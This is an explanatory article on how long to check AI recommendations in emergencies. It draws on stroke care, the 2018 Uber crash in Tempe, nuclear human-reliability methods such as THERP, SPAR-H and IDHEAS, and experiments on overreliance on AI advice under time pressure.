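# Speed and reliability in urgent AI-assisted decisions, and how to operate when the AI or its reviewers fail

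## Why urgent decisions trade checking against delay

Hospitals, ambulance services, vehicle makers and railways use AI systems to spot emergencies and to recommend or carry out a response. A program may flag a likely stroke on a brain scan or detect an obstacle in a car's path. These systems make mistakes, so a person or a second program usually checks them. A doctor may look at the scan, for example, or a driver may watch the road. Checking takes time, and while a few minutes' delay does little harm in most office work, in an emergency it can injure or kill. The people who design and run these systems must therefore decide how much delay to accept for checking, and how to carry on when the AI system or its reviewers are unavailable.

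In some emergencies, the harm from delay builds up minute by minute. In an ischaemic stroke, a clot cuts off the blood supply to part of the brain. A drug can dissolve the clot (thrombolysis), but it can also cause bleeding. The team therefore scans the head first to rule out a bleed as the cause of the stroke, and tries to exclude other conditions that look like a stroke. Brain tissue dies during these checks. *Door-to-Needle Optimization in Acute Ischemic Stroke* (Chaudhary, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) puts the loss in a typical large-vessel blockage at about 1.9 million neurons a minute. Doctors who give the drug within ninety minutes of the first symptoms need to treat about five patients for one extra good outcome. Between three and four and a half hours, they need to treat about fifteen.

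Braking for an obstacle is different, because there is a last moment at which it can still prevent the collision. In March 2018, a test car controlled by Uber's automated driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it discarded the record of her movement that it could have used to predict her path. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to stop. Uber had limited how hard and how abruptly the software could brake, and a simple calculation from those limits gives a stopping distance of about 42 metres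 at the car's speed, or about 2.1 seconds of travel.

The software then held back the brakes for one more second while it verified the hazard. Uber had added this pause because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The design also ruled out hard braking when it could only make a crash less severe, not prevent it. The NTSB found that this choice had increased the risk of testing on public roads, and Uber changed it afterwards.

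### The terms

*Time available* runs from the first sign of a problem until action can no longer prevent the harm. *Time required* is the time it takes to detect, diagnose, decide and act. The *time margin* is time available minus time required. In Tempe, the time available was about 3.5 seconds, and the software took 4.4 seconds just to recognise the danger. The margin was therefore about minus 0.9 seconds before the verification pause began and minus 1.9 seconds after it. These figures are rough, leave out swerving, and cover only the software. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, but the operator was looking down at the centre console until about a second before impact.

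In practice, both the time required and the time available vary. Research for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) on reactor operators aims to estimate the probability that the time required exceeds the time available. The NRC's method for analysing operators' errors also counts coordination between teams as a separate part of the response, alongside detection, understanding, decision and action, because a response can be slow even when each team works quickly.

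*Decision latency* is the time between the information's arrival and the decision, including any wait for a computer or a reviewer. *Review depth* is how much of an AI output and its basis a person checks before acting on it. A radiologist's review is shallow if they only glance at the region a program has marked, and deep if they read the whole scan as if the program did not exist.

A *degraded mode* is a planned way of operating with reduced functions, speed or volume after part of a system has failed. A *safe state* is a condition the system can remain in without causing unacceptable risk. FAME's *Safe state* (2025), an entry in a taxonomy for automated driving, takes nearly the same definition from the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262. That standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), gives the example of a system with two temperature sensors. If their readings differ by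 5 °C or more, the system treats the difference as a fault and switches to a safe state. The comparison is very fast, but it misses cases where both sensors go wrong together.

A safe state matters here because delay does little harm once a system is in one. A stopped train can usually wait while somebody works out what is wrong, whereas delaying treatment for a stroke patient does further harm.

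### The expected-loss model

Let *t* be the minutes spent on checking, *e(t)* the probability that the decision is still wrong after that much checking, *C* the cost of an error, and *D(t)* the cost of the delay. The expected loss, meaning the average loss over many such cases, is

$$L(t) = C \cdot e(t) + D(t)$$

Checking normally lowers the first term and raises the second. It is worth continuing while another minute prevents more harm than it causes, and it should stop when the harm prevented equals the harm caused, at $-C\,e'(t) = D'(t)$.

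As an invented example, suppose the error probability after *t* minutes of checking is $0.02 + 0.20\,e^{-t/2}$ (where *e* is about 2.718), an error causes a loss of 100 units, and each minute of delay causes a loss of 5.

| Minutes of checking | Expected cost of errors | Cost of delay | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.0 | 0 | 22.0 |
| 1 | 14.1 | 5.0 | 19.1 |
| 1.4 | 11.9 | 7.0 | 18.9 |
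| 2 | 9.4 | 10.0 | 19.4 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 25.0 | 28.6 |

Each minute of checking adds 5 units of expected loss from delay. The first minute removes almost 8 units of expected error, but the second removes a little under 5, so checking for two full minutes is slightly worse than stopping after one. The best stopping point is about 1.4 minutes. Anybody who checks for longer than about 3.2 minutes does worse overall than somebody who does not check at all, even though the decision keeps getting more accurate.

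The best checking time depends heavily on the inputs. If each minute of delay adds a loss of 10 units or more, it is best not to check at all. If an error causes a loss of 1,000 units instead of 100, it is worth checking for about six minutes. The 0.02 represents errors that checking can't find. It adds 2 units of loss to every row of the table, so it doesn't affect when to stop checking.

Suppose there is also a hard deadline of one minute. Action after that achieves nothing, and missing the deadline causes the same 100-unit loss as an error. The earlier stopping point of 1.4 minutes is now too late. Up to the deadline, each second of checking still prevents more loss than the delay adds, so the best choice is to check for the whole minute, with a loss of about 19.1 units. If the action itself takes twenty seconds, checking has to stop at forty seconds. A two-minute deadline would change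 nothing, because the gradual loss from delay already makes it best to stop at 1.4 minutes.

*Time-Critical Action* (Horvitz and Seiver, 2013), by a computer scientist and a critical-care doctor, makes the same distinction. It uses "urgency" for a loss that keeps growing with delay and "deadline" for one that is negligible until a certain moment and then large. It adds the uncertain deadline, which is common and much worse. If the deadline in the invented example is equally likely to fall anywhere between 30 and 90 seconds, the average is still one minute, but a person who checks for that full minute is too late half the time, and the expected loss jumps to about 62. The best choice is to stop at 30 seconds, the last moment that is certain to be in time, which halves the checking time and brings the loss to about 20.1.

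Their own measure, the expected cost of delayed action, is the difference in expected value between taking the best action now and taking the best action later. NASA's Vista system used it to decide which possible faults to show first to the engineers monitoring the Space Shuttle. Horvitz and Seiver also give a version that allows for the chance of people picking the wrong action after the delay, which is closer to L(t).

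Judging the harm a delay could do requires looking beyond the most likely diagnosis. In one of their cases, their trauma program assessed an unconscious motorcyclist and ranked severe, permanent brain injury first. Speed makes little difference to such an injury. But the program also gave a probability of 0.1 to bleeding inside the skull, where speed matters a great deal, and that possibility was the reason to send the patient to a trauma centre at once.

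The same paper describes first aid as a way to gain time. Roadside treatment takes some minutes and, if it works, reverses some minutes' worth of deterioration. On this simplified account, treatment is worthwhile when it reverses more minutes of deterioration than it takes to give.

Delay also changes how sure a decision maker needs to be. *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty* (2013), which Horvitz and Rutledge first presented at a conference in 1991, works this out for a choice between two actions. In an invented example, a needless treatment does 5 units of harm and a needed one does 45 units of good, so treatment is worthwhile once the probability of disease passes 5 / (5 + 45), or 10 percent. If delay cuts the benefit to 15 units, the threshold rises to 25 percent. Treating a patient with a 20 percent probability of disease is therefore worthwhile early but not after the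 delay. Further checking makes the probability estimate more precise, but the threshold rises while the checking continues.

### What the model leaves open

The difficulty is that hardly anyone knows *e(t)*. Drawing the curve requires measuring the error rate of the same process at several speeds, on comparable cases, and most studies measure only one speed. *Diagnosing cerebral ischemia with door-to-thrombolysis times below 20 minutes*, by Pihlasviita, Mattila and colleagues, followed 1,015 suspected stroke patients through a very fast emergency department in Helsinki. Doctors got the first diagnosis wrong in 150 cases (14.8 percent) and gave 13 patients a clot-dissolving drug they did not need. A detailed review found eight cases in which the mistake possibly or probably made the outcome worse, and no deaths from misdiagnosis. These results are reassuring about this department, which had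 specialist staff and long practice. But the study had no slower group for comparison, so it gives only one point on the curve, not the slope, which determines when to stop checking.

Even the one point is easy to misread. ACEP Now's *The Harm of Missing Mimics* (2021) states that 70 of the misdiagnosed patients had delays in appropriate treatment. The Helsinki abstract reports that misdiagnosis altered the management of 70 patients, but only 27 of the changes it lists are delays. Most of the others are unnecessary treatments.

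The delay curve is better known, though it is not the straight line of the invented example. *To Tube or Not to Tube?*, a review of stroke treatment, says the relation between time and brain damage is probably not linear. It gives a number needed to treat that rises from 3.6 to 5.9 over the first four and a half hours and then to 19.3. (These differ from Chaudhary and colleagues' figures, but both sets rise with delay.) The two reviews disagree about the drug's harm. Chaudhary and colleagues hold that it stays fixed while the benefit shrinks, citing the pooled trials in Emberson et al. (2014), *Effect of treatment delay, age, and stroke severity*, where the relative increase in fatal bleeding was similar at every delay. *To Tube or Not to Tube?* reports that harm rises with delay, from one in every 65 treated patients to one in every 14. Both may be right, because one figure concerns fatal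 bleeding and the other functional outcome. In either case, the balance of benefit and harm is worse for late treatment than for early treatment, but the threshold for giving the drug late depends on which kind of harm is counted.

The model is also wrong to assume that speed always reduces accuracy. *Reducing in-hospital delay to 20 minutes in stroke thrombolysis* (2012) records how the Helsinki hospital cut the median time from arrival to treatment from 105 minutes in 1998 to 20 in 2011, mostly by moving work to before the patient arrived. In the routine Chaudhary and colleagues describe, the ambulance crew phones ahead, staff keep the scanner free, the patient goes from the stretcher straight onto the scanner table, and somebody mixes the drug before the scan if the signs point strongly to a clot. None of these steps removes a check, though the team does postpone some. For example, imaging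 of the blood vessels, which had doubled the delay, now comes after the first dose.

A programme called Target: Stroke spread similar methods across the United States. In its first phase, which covered 71,169 patients, the median time fell from 77 to 67 minutes, and deaths in hospital and serious bleeds also became less common. Treating lower-risk patients would produce the same improvement in outcomes, so Chaudhary and colleagues are wrong to take that improvement as proof that hospitals had not done so. Patients who only seem to have a stroke rarely bleed from the drug, so a hurried hospital that treated more of them by mistake could also report a lower bleeding rate. *Stroke mimics*, a review of these look-alike conditions, reports that shorter times are associated with a higher risk of treating such patients.

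Hospitals probably first gained speed by cutting out waiting, which required no loss of checking, and the trade-off probably began to matter only when they had to shorten the thinking to go any faster. Official advice still favours speed. *Guidelines for the Management of Acute Ischemic Stroke Published* (Practical Neurology, 2026) reports that the 2026 American guidelines emphasise rapid treatment and streamlined imaging. But anyone who claims that a check is too slow, or that a shortcut is too risky, should have to show it for the process in question.

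Horvitz and Barry note in *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (2013) that in many urgent situations, further information is irrelevant or will not arrive before somebody has to act. Checking may still catch a mistake in reading what is already on the screen. If it cannot, the error curve is flat and the best checking time is zero.

### Where the time goes

A single figure for decision latency combines three kinds of delay. The first is computing time, when the program processes the data and may run further tests on its own output, as the Uber software did during its one-second pause. The second is review time, when a person reads the output and decides, and its length depends largely on the depth of the review. The Helsinki neurologists kept theirs short by asking only for a stroke severity score and the few facts that bear on the drug. Computing time and review time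 can both lower the chance of error, so both count toward *t* in the model.

The third kind is the queue, where a case waits until a reviewer is free. Nobody checks the case during that time, so the wait adds to the harm from delay without reducing the harm from error. This is why the Helsinki routine has the neurologist in the emergency department before the patient arrives.

Even a short queue can make a review not worth waiting for. In the invented example, acting at once on the unchecked AI output has an expected loss of 22, and a review of the ideal length reduces this to 18.9, a gain of about 3.1 units. Waiting adds 5 units of loss a minute, so a wait of 37 seconds cancels the gain, and anyone who expects a longer wait does better to act without the review. With the one-minute deadline, waiting also reduces the time left for checking, so the longest worthwhile wait falls to about 25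 seconds.

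## How safety engineers budget time for human action

Nuclear engineers decide whether a safety plan can rely on a person based on how much time that person would have to act. If an accident develops faster than people can reliably understand it, the plant needs automatic protection, however skilled its operators are. Engineers in chemical plants and car companies count time in much the same way.

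### The 30-minute rule

In a safety analysis, engineers "credit" an action when they count on it to prevent harm. Nuclear engineers commonly credit nothing that operators do in roughly the first 30 minutes of an accident. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), guidance for inspectors from the British nuclear regulator ONR, says that faults needing a response within about 30 minutes should trigger the safety systems automatically. Those systems need enough capacity, such as enough cooling water, to work unaided for the whole period. Operators may still start a system early, and they may step in if one fails, but the design should stop them from switching off a system that is responding correctly.

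The time budget starts when the control room receives the signal that the plant needs a safety system. Operators then detect the problem, diagnose it and plan a response. Engineers must assume that the operators start acting no earlier than minute 30, even if they are ready sooner. The operators must finish before the latest time the safety system can start and still work.

Suppose operators need 12 minutes to work out what to do and 5 minutes to do it. They would finish at minute 17, but the safety analysis assumes they finish at minute 35. If the safety system must be running by minute 25, it has to be automatic, even though the operators would probably have started it with eight minutes to spare. If they needed 40 minutes to work out what to do, the analysis would assume they finish at minute 45.

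The 30-minute rule is based on the reasoning that people are most likely to err just after an accident begins, when they are under stress and face many alarms without yet understanding the situation. It requires designers to build automatic systems large enough to cover that period. ONR states that the 30-minute figure does not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need.

ONR also accepts that 30 minutes can be too cautious. An analysis may assume a much faster reaction from a crane driver, who already has the controls in hand, gets a clear alarm and always has the same correct response, which is to stop. For work out in the plant, away from the control room, international guidance suggests 60 minutes, and ONR warns that even this may be too short. The rule covers only accidents that the plant must withstand by design. Analysts use realistic times when they estimate overall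 risk.

The American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984) set minimum response times that a design had to allow before its safety analysis could credit an operator's action. A design that could not allow this time needed automatic protection or a change to the system. The 1994 edition, *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions*, used separate calculations for diagnosis time and action time. The current edition, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), also covers how plants validate and track these times.

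The US regulator, the NRC, considered imposing a time criterion itself. NRC's *Item B-17* records that it identified the issue in 1978 and assessed it in 1982. Its staff assumed that automatic controls fail about once in 10,000 demands, and that trained operators fail once in 100 during the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later on. On these assumptions, automating an early action would cut its failure rate a hundredfold. But the staff thought a more detailed analysis could change their estimate of value for money by a factor of ten to a hundred in either direction. In 2000, the NRC closed the issue without new requirements, because plants had by then improved their training, simulators and emergency procedures.

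### A curve in place of a cut-off

A 30-minute cut-off does not tell an analyst how likely operators are to fail at minute 20 or minute 40. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann supplied such figures in 1983, in Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*. Their method is known as THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. Its time-reliability curve gives the probability that a control-room crew has still not correctly diagnosed an abnormal event a certain number of minutes after a clear signal. The values usually quoted from its main diagnosis table are:

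| Minutes since the signal | Probability of no correct diagnosis | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | none given |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.01 to 1 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.001 to 0.1 |
| 30 | 0.001 | 0.0001 to 0.01 |
| 60 | 0.0001 | 0.000003 to 0.003 |

Between 10 and 30 minutes, each additional 10 minutes makes failure ten times less likely. The next tenfold reduction takes another 30 minutes. The handbook also gives more pessimistic estimates for a quick first analysis, with a failure probability of 0.5 at 10 minutes and 0.01 at 30 minutes.

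The curve describes a crew, so analysts can't simply apply it to one person working alone. It also leaves out mistakes in carrying out the response. Analysts take the probabilities of those mistakes from other tables in the handbook, adjust them for stress and experience, and add up the probabilities of all the ways the task can fail.

THERP's curve shows how many crews have reached the right diagnosis by a given time. The expected-loss model needs a different error curve, one that shows how much a crew that already has an answer would gain from checking it for another minute.

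### SPAR-H and IDHEAS

SPAR-H, a simplified method that the NRC uses, replaces the curve with a few multipliers. Kelly and Boring (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a training course for the NRC, explain the calculation. The analyst starts with a failure probability of 0.01 for a diagnosis or 0.001 for an action, then multiplies it by a number for each of eight factors, including stress, complexity and training. For a diagnosis, available time counts as follows, where "nominal" means the time that is normally enough:

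| Time available for diagnosis | Effect on the failure probability |
|---|---|
| Inadequate | Failure is certain |
| Barely adequate, about two-thirds of nominal | × 10 |
| Nominal | × 1 |
| Extra: up to twice nominal, and over 30 minutes | × 0.1 |
| Expansive: more than twice nominal, and over 30 minutes | × 0.01 |

Because of the 30-minute condition, a person who has ten minutes for an urgent diagnosis gets no reduction for spare time, even if the diagnosis normally takes two minutes.

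In one of the course's examples, operators must restore a plant's supply of cooling water. They have just enough time (× 10), high stress (× 2) and a highly complex task (× 5). The failure probability rises from 0.001 to 0.1. When three or more factors are unfavourable, SPAR-H also applies a correction that keeps the result below 1:

$$P = \frac{P_0 F}{P_0(F-1)+1}$$

$P_0$ is the starting probability and *F* is the product of the multipliers. With $P_0 = 0.001$ and $F = 100$, the result is about 0.091, which the course rounds to 0.1.

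The multipliers are easy to use but coarse. Changing the diagnosis time from "nominal" to "barely adequate" makes the estimated chance of failure ten times higher, even though the difference may be only a minute or two and two analysts could easily disagree about which rating applies.

The NRC's newer method, IDHEAS (the Integrated Human Event Analysis System), separates running out of time from making a mistake when there is enough time. If $P_t$ is the probability of running out of time, and $P_c$ is the probability of a mistake despite having enough time, the total is

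$$P = 1-(1-P_t)(1-P_c)$$

To find $P_t$, the analyst needs to know how much the time required varies between crews and occasions, not just the average. To find $P_c$, the analyst considers how each part of the response could go wrong and which conditions make each failure more likely. The NRC lists twenty such conditions, including time pressure. A shortage of time can therefore increase both $P_t$ and $P_c$, because people may miss the deadline and may also make more mistakes as they hurry to meet it.

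### Chemical plants and cars

In a chemical plant, a blocked pipe or a failed valve may take some time to cause an explosion or a leak. The *process safety time* is the interval between the failure and the hazardous event if no protection acts. The operator has only part of that interval to respond. Suppose a cooling failure would burst a vessel after 20 minutes. If the temperature takes 6 minutes to reach the alarm level, and the vessel needs 4 minutes to cool once somebody opens a valve, the operator has 10 minutes to act.

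IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in the process industries, also limits how much an analysis can rely on the operator. If the alarm comes through the plant's ordinary control system, the analyst can claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk for the alarm and the response together, which means assuming they fail at least one time in ten. To claim more, the plant must design and maintain the alarm as a safety system under the standard. THERP's figure for a ten-minute diagnosis is also one in ten, but both figures are cautious round numbers, so their agreement is weak evidence for either.

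These claims assume that the operator isn't busy with other alarms. EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of industrial equipment users, and the American standard ISA-18.2 both treat an average of about one alarm per operator every ten minutes as acceptable. ISA-18.2 sets the manageable maximum at about two every ten minutes and defines an alarm flood as more than ten in ten minutes. The limits are averages, but alarms tend to arrive together when something goes wrong.

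Cars usually allow far less time. In ISO 26262, the *fault-tolerant time interval* is the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. The car must detect the fault and reach a safe state within that interval. Suppose the interval is 200 milliseconds, the car tests itself every 100 milliseconds, and it needs 50 milliseconds after detecting a fault to reach a safe state. In the worst case, the fault occurs just after a test, the next test finds it, and the car is safe after 150 milliseconds. If the designer requires two failed tests in a row to avoid false alarms, the worst case becomes 250 milliseconds, which is too late. Uber's one-second verification pause in Tempe also used up time needed to respond. No driver can help within 200 milliseconds, since taking over a car takes seconds.

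### A ten-minute budget

Suppose the chemical operator with 10 minutes needs half a minute to notice the alarm, 5 minutes to diagnose the fault and 2 minutes to act. The time required is 7.5 minutes, leaving a time margin of 2.5 minutes. The plant then installs an AI system that recommends a response and explains it. If the operator takes 3 minutes to read the explanation in addition to the existing work, the time required rises to 10.5 minutes and the margin falls to minus 0.5 minutes.

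The explanation may speed up the diagnosis. It has to save at least half a minute for the operator to finish in time, and 3 minutes to restore the original margin. A summary that takes one minute to read would leave a margin of 1.5 minutes even if it saved no time. So before adding an explanation to an urgent task, designers need to know how long people take to read it and how much of their other work it replaces.

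A positive margin doesn't guarantee success either, because the time people need varies. Suppose the time required follows a bell curve with a mean of 7.5 minutes and a standard deviation of 1.5 minutes. The operator then runs out of time in about 5 percent of cases. With the same average margin but a standard deviation of 3 minutes, this rises to about 20 percent.

The IDHEAS formula lets us compare the two kinds of failure. With the smaller spread and a 1 percent chance of a mistake, an operator who doesn't read the explanation fails in about 6 percent of cases. If the operator spends 3 minutes reading it and saves no time elsewhere, they miss the deadline in about 63 percent of cases. Even if reading made mistakes ten times rarer, the total failure rate would still be about 63 percent.

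The same budget shows why alarm rates matter. If every alarm needed 7.5 minutes of work, one alarm every ten minutes would keep the operator busy three-quarters of the time, and two every ten minutes would be impossible to handle. Most alarms need much less work than this, and ISA-18.2's upper limit only makes sense if they do.

### How far to trust the numbers

The main criticism of these methods is that they rely heavily on expert judgement. According to Kelly and Boring, THERP draws on expert estimates as well as data from reactor control rooms, bomb-building and chemical processing. They warn that people are generally poor at turning what they know into probabilities, and that an expert's estimate should not replace measured data. HPOG's *QHRA Guidance*, written for the process industries rather than nuclear power, also lists a shortage of data among the practical problems of such analysis.

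Serious accidents are too rare to supply the missing data, so researchers use simulators. But to show with 95 percent confidence that crews fail less than once in 10,000 attempts, they would need about 30,000 attempts without a failure. They could roughly test the figure of one in ten at ten minutes with only a few dozen attempts. Simulators can therefore check the early part of the curve, but the low probabilities at 30 and 60 minutes remain mostly extrapolation.

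In the 1980s, the Electric Power Research Institute, the US power industry's research body, ran simulator experiments with crews from six nuclear plants. Its researchers observed 117 kinds of operator response and gathered more than 1,000 data points. The results supported a strong link between time and response when time was short, but did not confirm the effects of other factors the researchers had expected to matter. The link also appeared to differ between the two main types of American reactor. The experiments are therefore good evidence that time matters in a control room, though they give little support for a single curve relating time to response that holds everywhere.

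SPAR-H adds little independent support, because its developers derived its failure probabilities from THERP. Boring and Blackman, of Idaho National Laboratory, traced most of its multipliers to THERP as well. The two methods may therefore agree only because they rest on the same judgements.

Defenders reply that the methods still work better than the alternatives. Kelly and Boring state that THERP "validates as well or better than any other technique", but the other techniques may be weak too. In the 1990s, the British researcher Barry Kirwan and his colleagues tested THERP and two other methods on tasks with known error rates. About 72 percent of the estimates came within a factor of ten of the true value. So if an error happens once in 100 attempts, an analyst will usually put it between one in 10 and one in 1,000. This is useful for finding the most dangerous step in a procedure, but far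 too rough for choosing between a two-minute and a three-minute check.

A later international study compared predictions with the performance of real crews in a simulator at Halden, Norway. Predictions for the same task varied between methods, and between teams using the same method. The NRC designed IDHEAS partly to reduce this variation between analysts, but a panel of experts estimated the error probabilities in the version for reactors at power. For the broader version of IDHEAS, the NRC has gathered published data on human error, including how long tasks take, but the tables on task times use only a small part of what it collected. IDHEAS is the better model for urgent work because it separates lateness from error, but analysts still need local measurements to use it well.

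### What to measure for people who review AI output

Even a well-tested nuclear curve would not transfer directly to people who check an AI system. Instructors in the field joke about careless transfers by applying THERP's error rate for routine, repetitive tasks, 0.003 to 0.01 per action, to a concert pianist. At that rate, a Mozart movement with 3,996 keystrokes would have between 12 and 40 wrong notes in every performance.

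A control-room crew starts with an alarm and has to find the cause. A reviewer starts with a proposed answer, which may be wrong, and has to decide whether to accept it. A single curve for "correct decision by minute *t*" would hide the difference between catching the AI's errors and leaving its correct answers alone. Researchers would have to measure both. If *q* is the AI's error rate, *m(t)* the share of its errors that the reviewer misses, and *r(t)* the share of its correct answers that the reviewer wrongly overturns, the error rate after review is

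$$e(t) = q\,m(t) + (1-q)\,r(t)$$

Suppose an AI is wrong in 5 percent of cases, and a reviewer given one minute misses 60 percent of its errors and overturns 2 percent of its correct answers. The final error rate is 4.9 percent, so the review barely helps. If allowing three minutes cuts the missed errors to 30 percent and changes nothing else, the final rate falls to 3.4 percent. These numbers are invented, but experiments on people reviewing AI advice could provide real ones.

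Such experiments would need to test several deadlines, with the same kind of reviewer and screen as the real work. Researchers would also need to record how review times vary and how they change when other cases are waiting. Since *m(t)* depends only on cases where the AI is wrong, a trial of 1,000 ordinary cases would contain about 50 useful ones, or 12 or 13 for each of four deadlines. Researchers could plant extra errors, but reviewers who meet more errors than usual may check more carefully than they would at work.

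They would also have to test whether seeing the AI's answer first makes the reviewer more likely to repeat its mistake. THERP and SPAR-H use the term *dependence* for a similar problem between people, in which one failure makes the next more likely. Suppose a person working alone would fail once in 100 attempts. After an earlier failure, SPAR-H raises this to about 15 percent for moderate dependence and just over 50 percent for high dependence. SPAR-H's formulas are for successive tasks by plant staff, and they don't establish which level fits a doctor who has just read an AI's diagnosis. A trial could measure the effect by having some reviewers judge the case before seeing the AI's answer and others only afterwards.

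## How time pressure changes a person's review of AI advice

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues at Harvard, 2024) describes an experiment much like this, but with members of the public instead of doctors. The researchers showed people AI advice either before or after they gave their own answer, and put some of them under time pressure. They measured *overreliance*, the share of the AI's wrong or second-best recommendations that people followed. This is close to *m(t)*, the share of AI errors that a reviewer misses.

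### The alien patients

The participants played doctors treating sick aliens. For each alien, the screen listed the symptoms, five medicines and a set of rules. Under one rule, for example, an alien with migraine, thirst, bloating and low blood pressure needed tranquilizers. If the list of symptoms left out the low blood pressure, the participant had to work it out from another rule. Two medicines worked for each alien. The one that treated more of the symptoms scored 1, the other scored 0.5, and a wrong medicine scored 0.

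The AI recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time, the second-best 20 percent and a wrong one 20 percent, which gave it an average score of 0.70. It gave a reason that people could easily check. One group worked without the AI. A second group saw the advice together with the puzzle ("advice first"). A third answered alone, then saw the advice and could change their answer ("own answer first"). A mixed group got one of these three arrangements at random for each puzzle.

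Timed participants saw one clock for the whole shift and another that gave them 60 seconds for each alien. The 60-second clock turned orange with ten seconds left and red at zero. Participants who gave an initial answer then got 20 seconds to reconsider. They could all overrun these limits, so the clocks created pressure without enforcing a deadline.

In the first experiment, 159 people worked four five-minute shifts, with the clocks on in every other shift.

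| First experiment | Score, no clock | Seconds per alien | Overreliance | Score, clock | Seconds per alien | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.58 | 63 | – | 0.59 | 41 | – |
| Advice first | 0.74 | 48 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 39 | 0.56 |
| Own answer first | 0.75 | 65 | 0.37 | 0.75 | 56 | 0.42 |
| Mixed | 0.70 | 61 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 44 | 0.65 |

When the AI's advice came first, overreliance was only slightly higher under time pressure, and chance could explain the difference (p = 0.13). Time pressure also had a lasting effect, which made the comparison less clear. People who began without it worked slowly in their first shift, but after one timed shift they kept up the faster pace when the pressure was removed. Practice may account for part of this. If the habit carries over to real work, staff may keep checking quickly after a rush ends.

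The second experiment avoided this problem by having each of its 316 participants work a single 20-minute shift, with the clocks either on or off throughout.

| Second experiment | Score, no clock | Seconds per alien | Overreliance | Score, clock | Seconds per alien | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 | 86 | – | 0.51 | 44 | – |
| Advice first | 0.77 | 76 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 41 | 0.59 |
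| Own answer first | 0.79 | 79 | 0.36 | 0.76 | 55 | 0.44 |
| Mixed | 0.73 | 76 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 54 | 0.44 |

This time, time pressure clearly raised overreliance in the advice-first group, from 0.41 to 0.59 (p = 0.008). Under time pressure, this group was faster than the other two AI groups and followed more bad advice than they did. Without time pressure, the three groups did not differ significantly in speed or overreliance. Their scores did not differ significantly with or without time pressure.

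### Why accuracy held up

Despite the rise in overreliance, time pressure in the second experiment lowered accuracy mainly for people without the AI, whose average score fell from 0.66 to 0.51. With advice first, the average fell only from 0.77 to 0.74.

The overreliance figure covers only the 40 percent of puzzles where the AI's advice was not the best, so a rise of 18 percentage points affects about 7 puzzles in 100. Even in those, the second-best medicine earned half marks, and some participants would have chosen wrongly anyway. In the other 60 percent, following the AI was both right and quick. A person who copied every recommendation would have scored about 0.70, so heavier reliance moved the average score toward 0.70, not zero.

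Working faster also lets participants treat more patients. Under time pressure, a participant who sees the AI's advice first takes 41 seconds per alien, which works out to about 29 aliens and roughly 22 points in 20 minutes. A participant who answers before seeing the advice, under the same time pressure, treats about 22 aliens and earns 17 points. One who sees the advice first without time pressure treats 16 and earns 12. These are rough estimates based on group averages. If a queue of aliens is waiting, showing the advice first under time pressure does the most good here, even though participants also accept the most bad advice that way.

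If the AI had been worse, with an average score of 0.40, relying on it would probably have lowered hurried participants' scores below the 0.51 that people achieved alone. The order of advice may still affect accuracy, even though the difference in scores wasn't significant. Under time pressure, scores were 0.02 higher when participants gave their own answer before seeing the advice than when they saw the advice first. The standard errors allow a true advantage of up to about 0.06, which would matter to an emergency department.

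People also differed in ways the averages don't show. Those who followed a lot of bad advice in the first half of the shift tended to do so in the second half. The researchers grouped people by how much bad advice they followed in the first half, then scored them on the second. Under time pressure, the people who had followed less bad advice scored higher than both the AI alone and people working without it. The others did not score significantly higher than the AI alone.

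No personality trait reliably predicted who would follow bad advice. Swaroop and colleagues also report that overreliance was associated with faster answers, but the correlations they give (−0.04 and −0.02) are far too small to be significant in groups of this size, so the reporting probably contains a mistake.

### From puzzles to clinicians

Everything participants needed to solve the puzzles was on the screen. A clinician also draws on years of knowledge, and can examine the patient or ask another question. This could help the clinician spot bad advice faster, but it could also make it easier to accept a plausible recommendation without working through it. Swaroop and colleagues suspect that the unfamiliar rules kept all participants reasoning carefully. If so, their experiments may understate the benefit of answering before seeing the AI's advice.

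Mistakes in the puzzles also harmed nobody, and the AI gave less than the best advice four times in ten, whereas reviewers who rarely meet an error may stop expecting one. The experiments show that time pressure and the order of advice can interact, but a hospital could not use the figures to set a time limit for its doctors.

Some evidence suggests that doctors working alone make more mistakes when rushed. *The PERFORM Study* (Martinelli, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) gave 24 trainee doctors in obstetrics and gynaecology 60 multiple-choice cases. The trainees got 73.2 percent right on the 40 untimed cases and 49.6 percent on the 20 timed ones. But the timed cases seem to have been harder, because eight language models also did worse on them (67.5 percent against 76.9), and a time limit should hardly affect a language model. To correct for difficulty, the researchers multiplied the trainees'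 timed score by 1.139, which equals the ratio of the models' two scores. The corrected score is 56.5 percent, still about 17 percentage points below the untimed one.

That is close to the 0.15 drop among people who solved the alien puzzles without the AI. But the correction assumes that cases that are hard for a language model are equally hard for a trainee. The trainees and the models also answered separately, so the study's estimates of how much AI would help trainees are calculations, and it did not test how a hurried doctor treats AI advice.

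### Which stage loses the time

A deadline can cut the time a person has before seeing the advice, or the time they have to consider it afterwards. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, varied these two periods separately, in tasks that involved spatial reasoning and estimating counts. Participants answered alone, saw the AI's suggestion and then gave a final answer. They were more likely to follow the AI when they had more time to give the final answer. The effect of the time before their first answer depended on the task. People tended to stick with their first answer.

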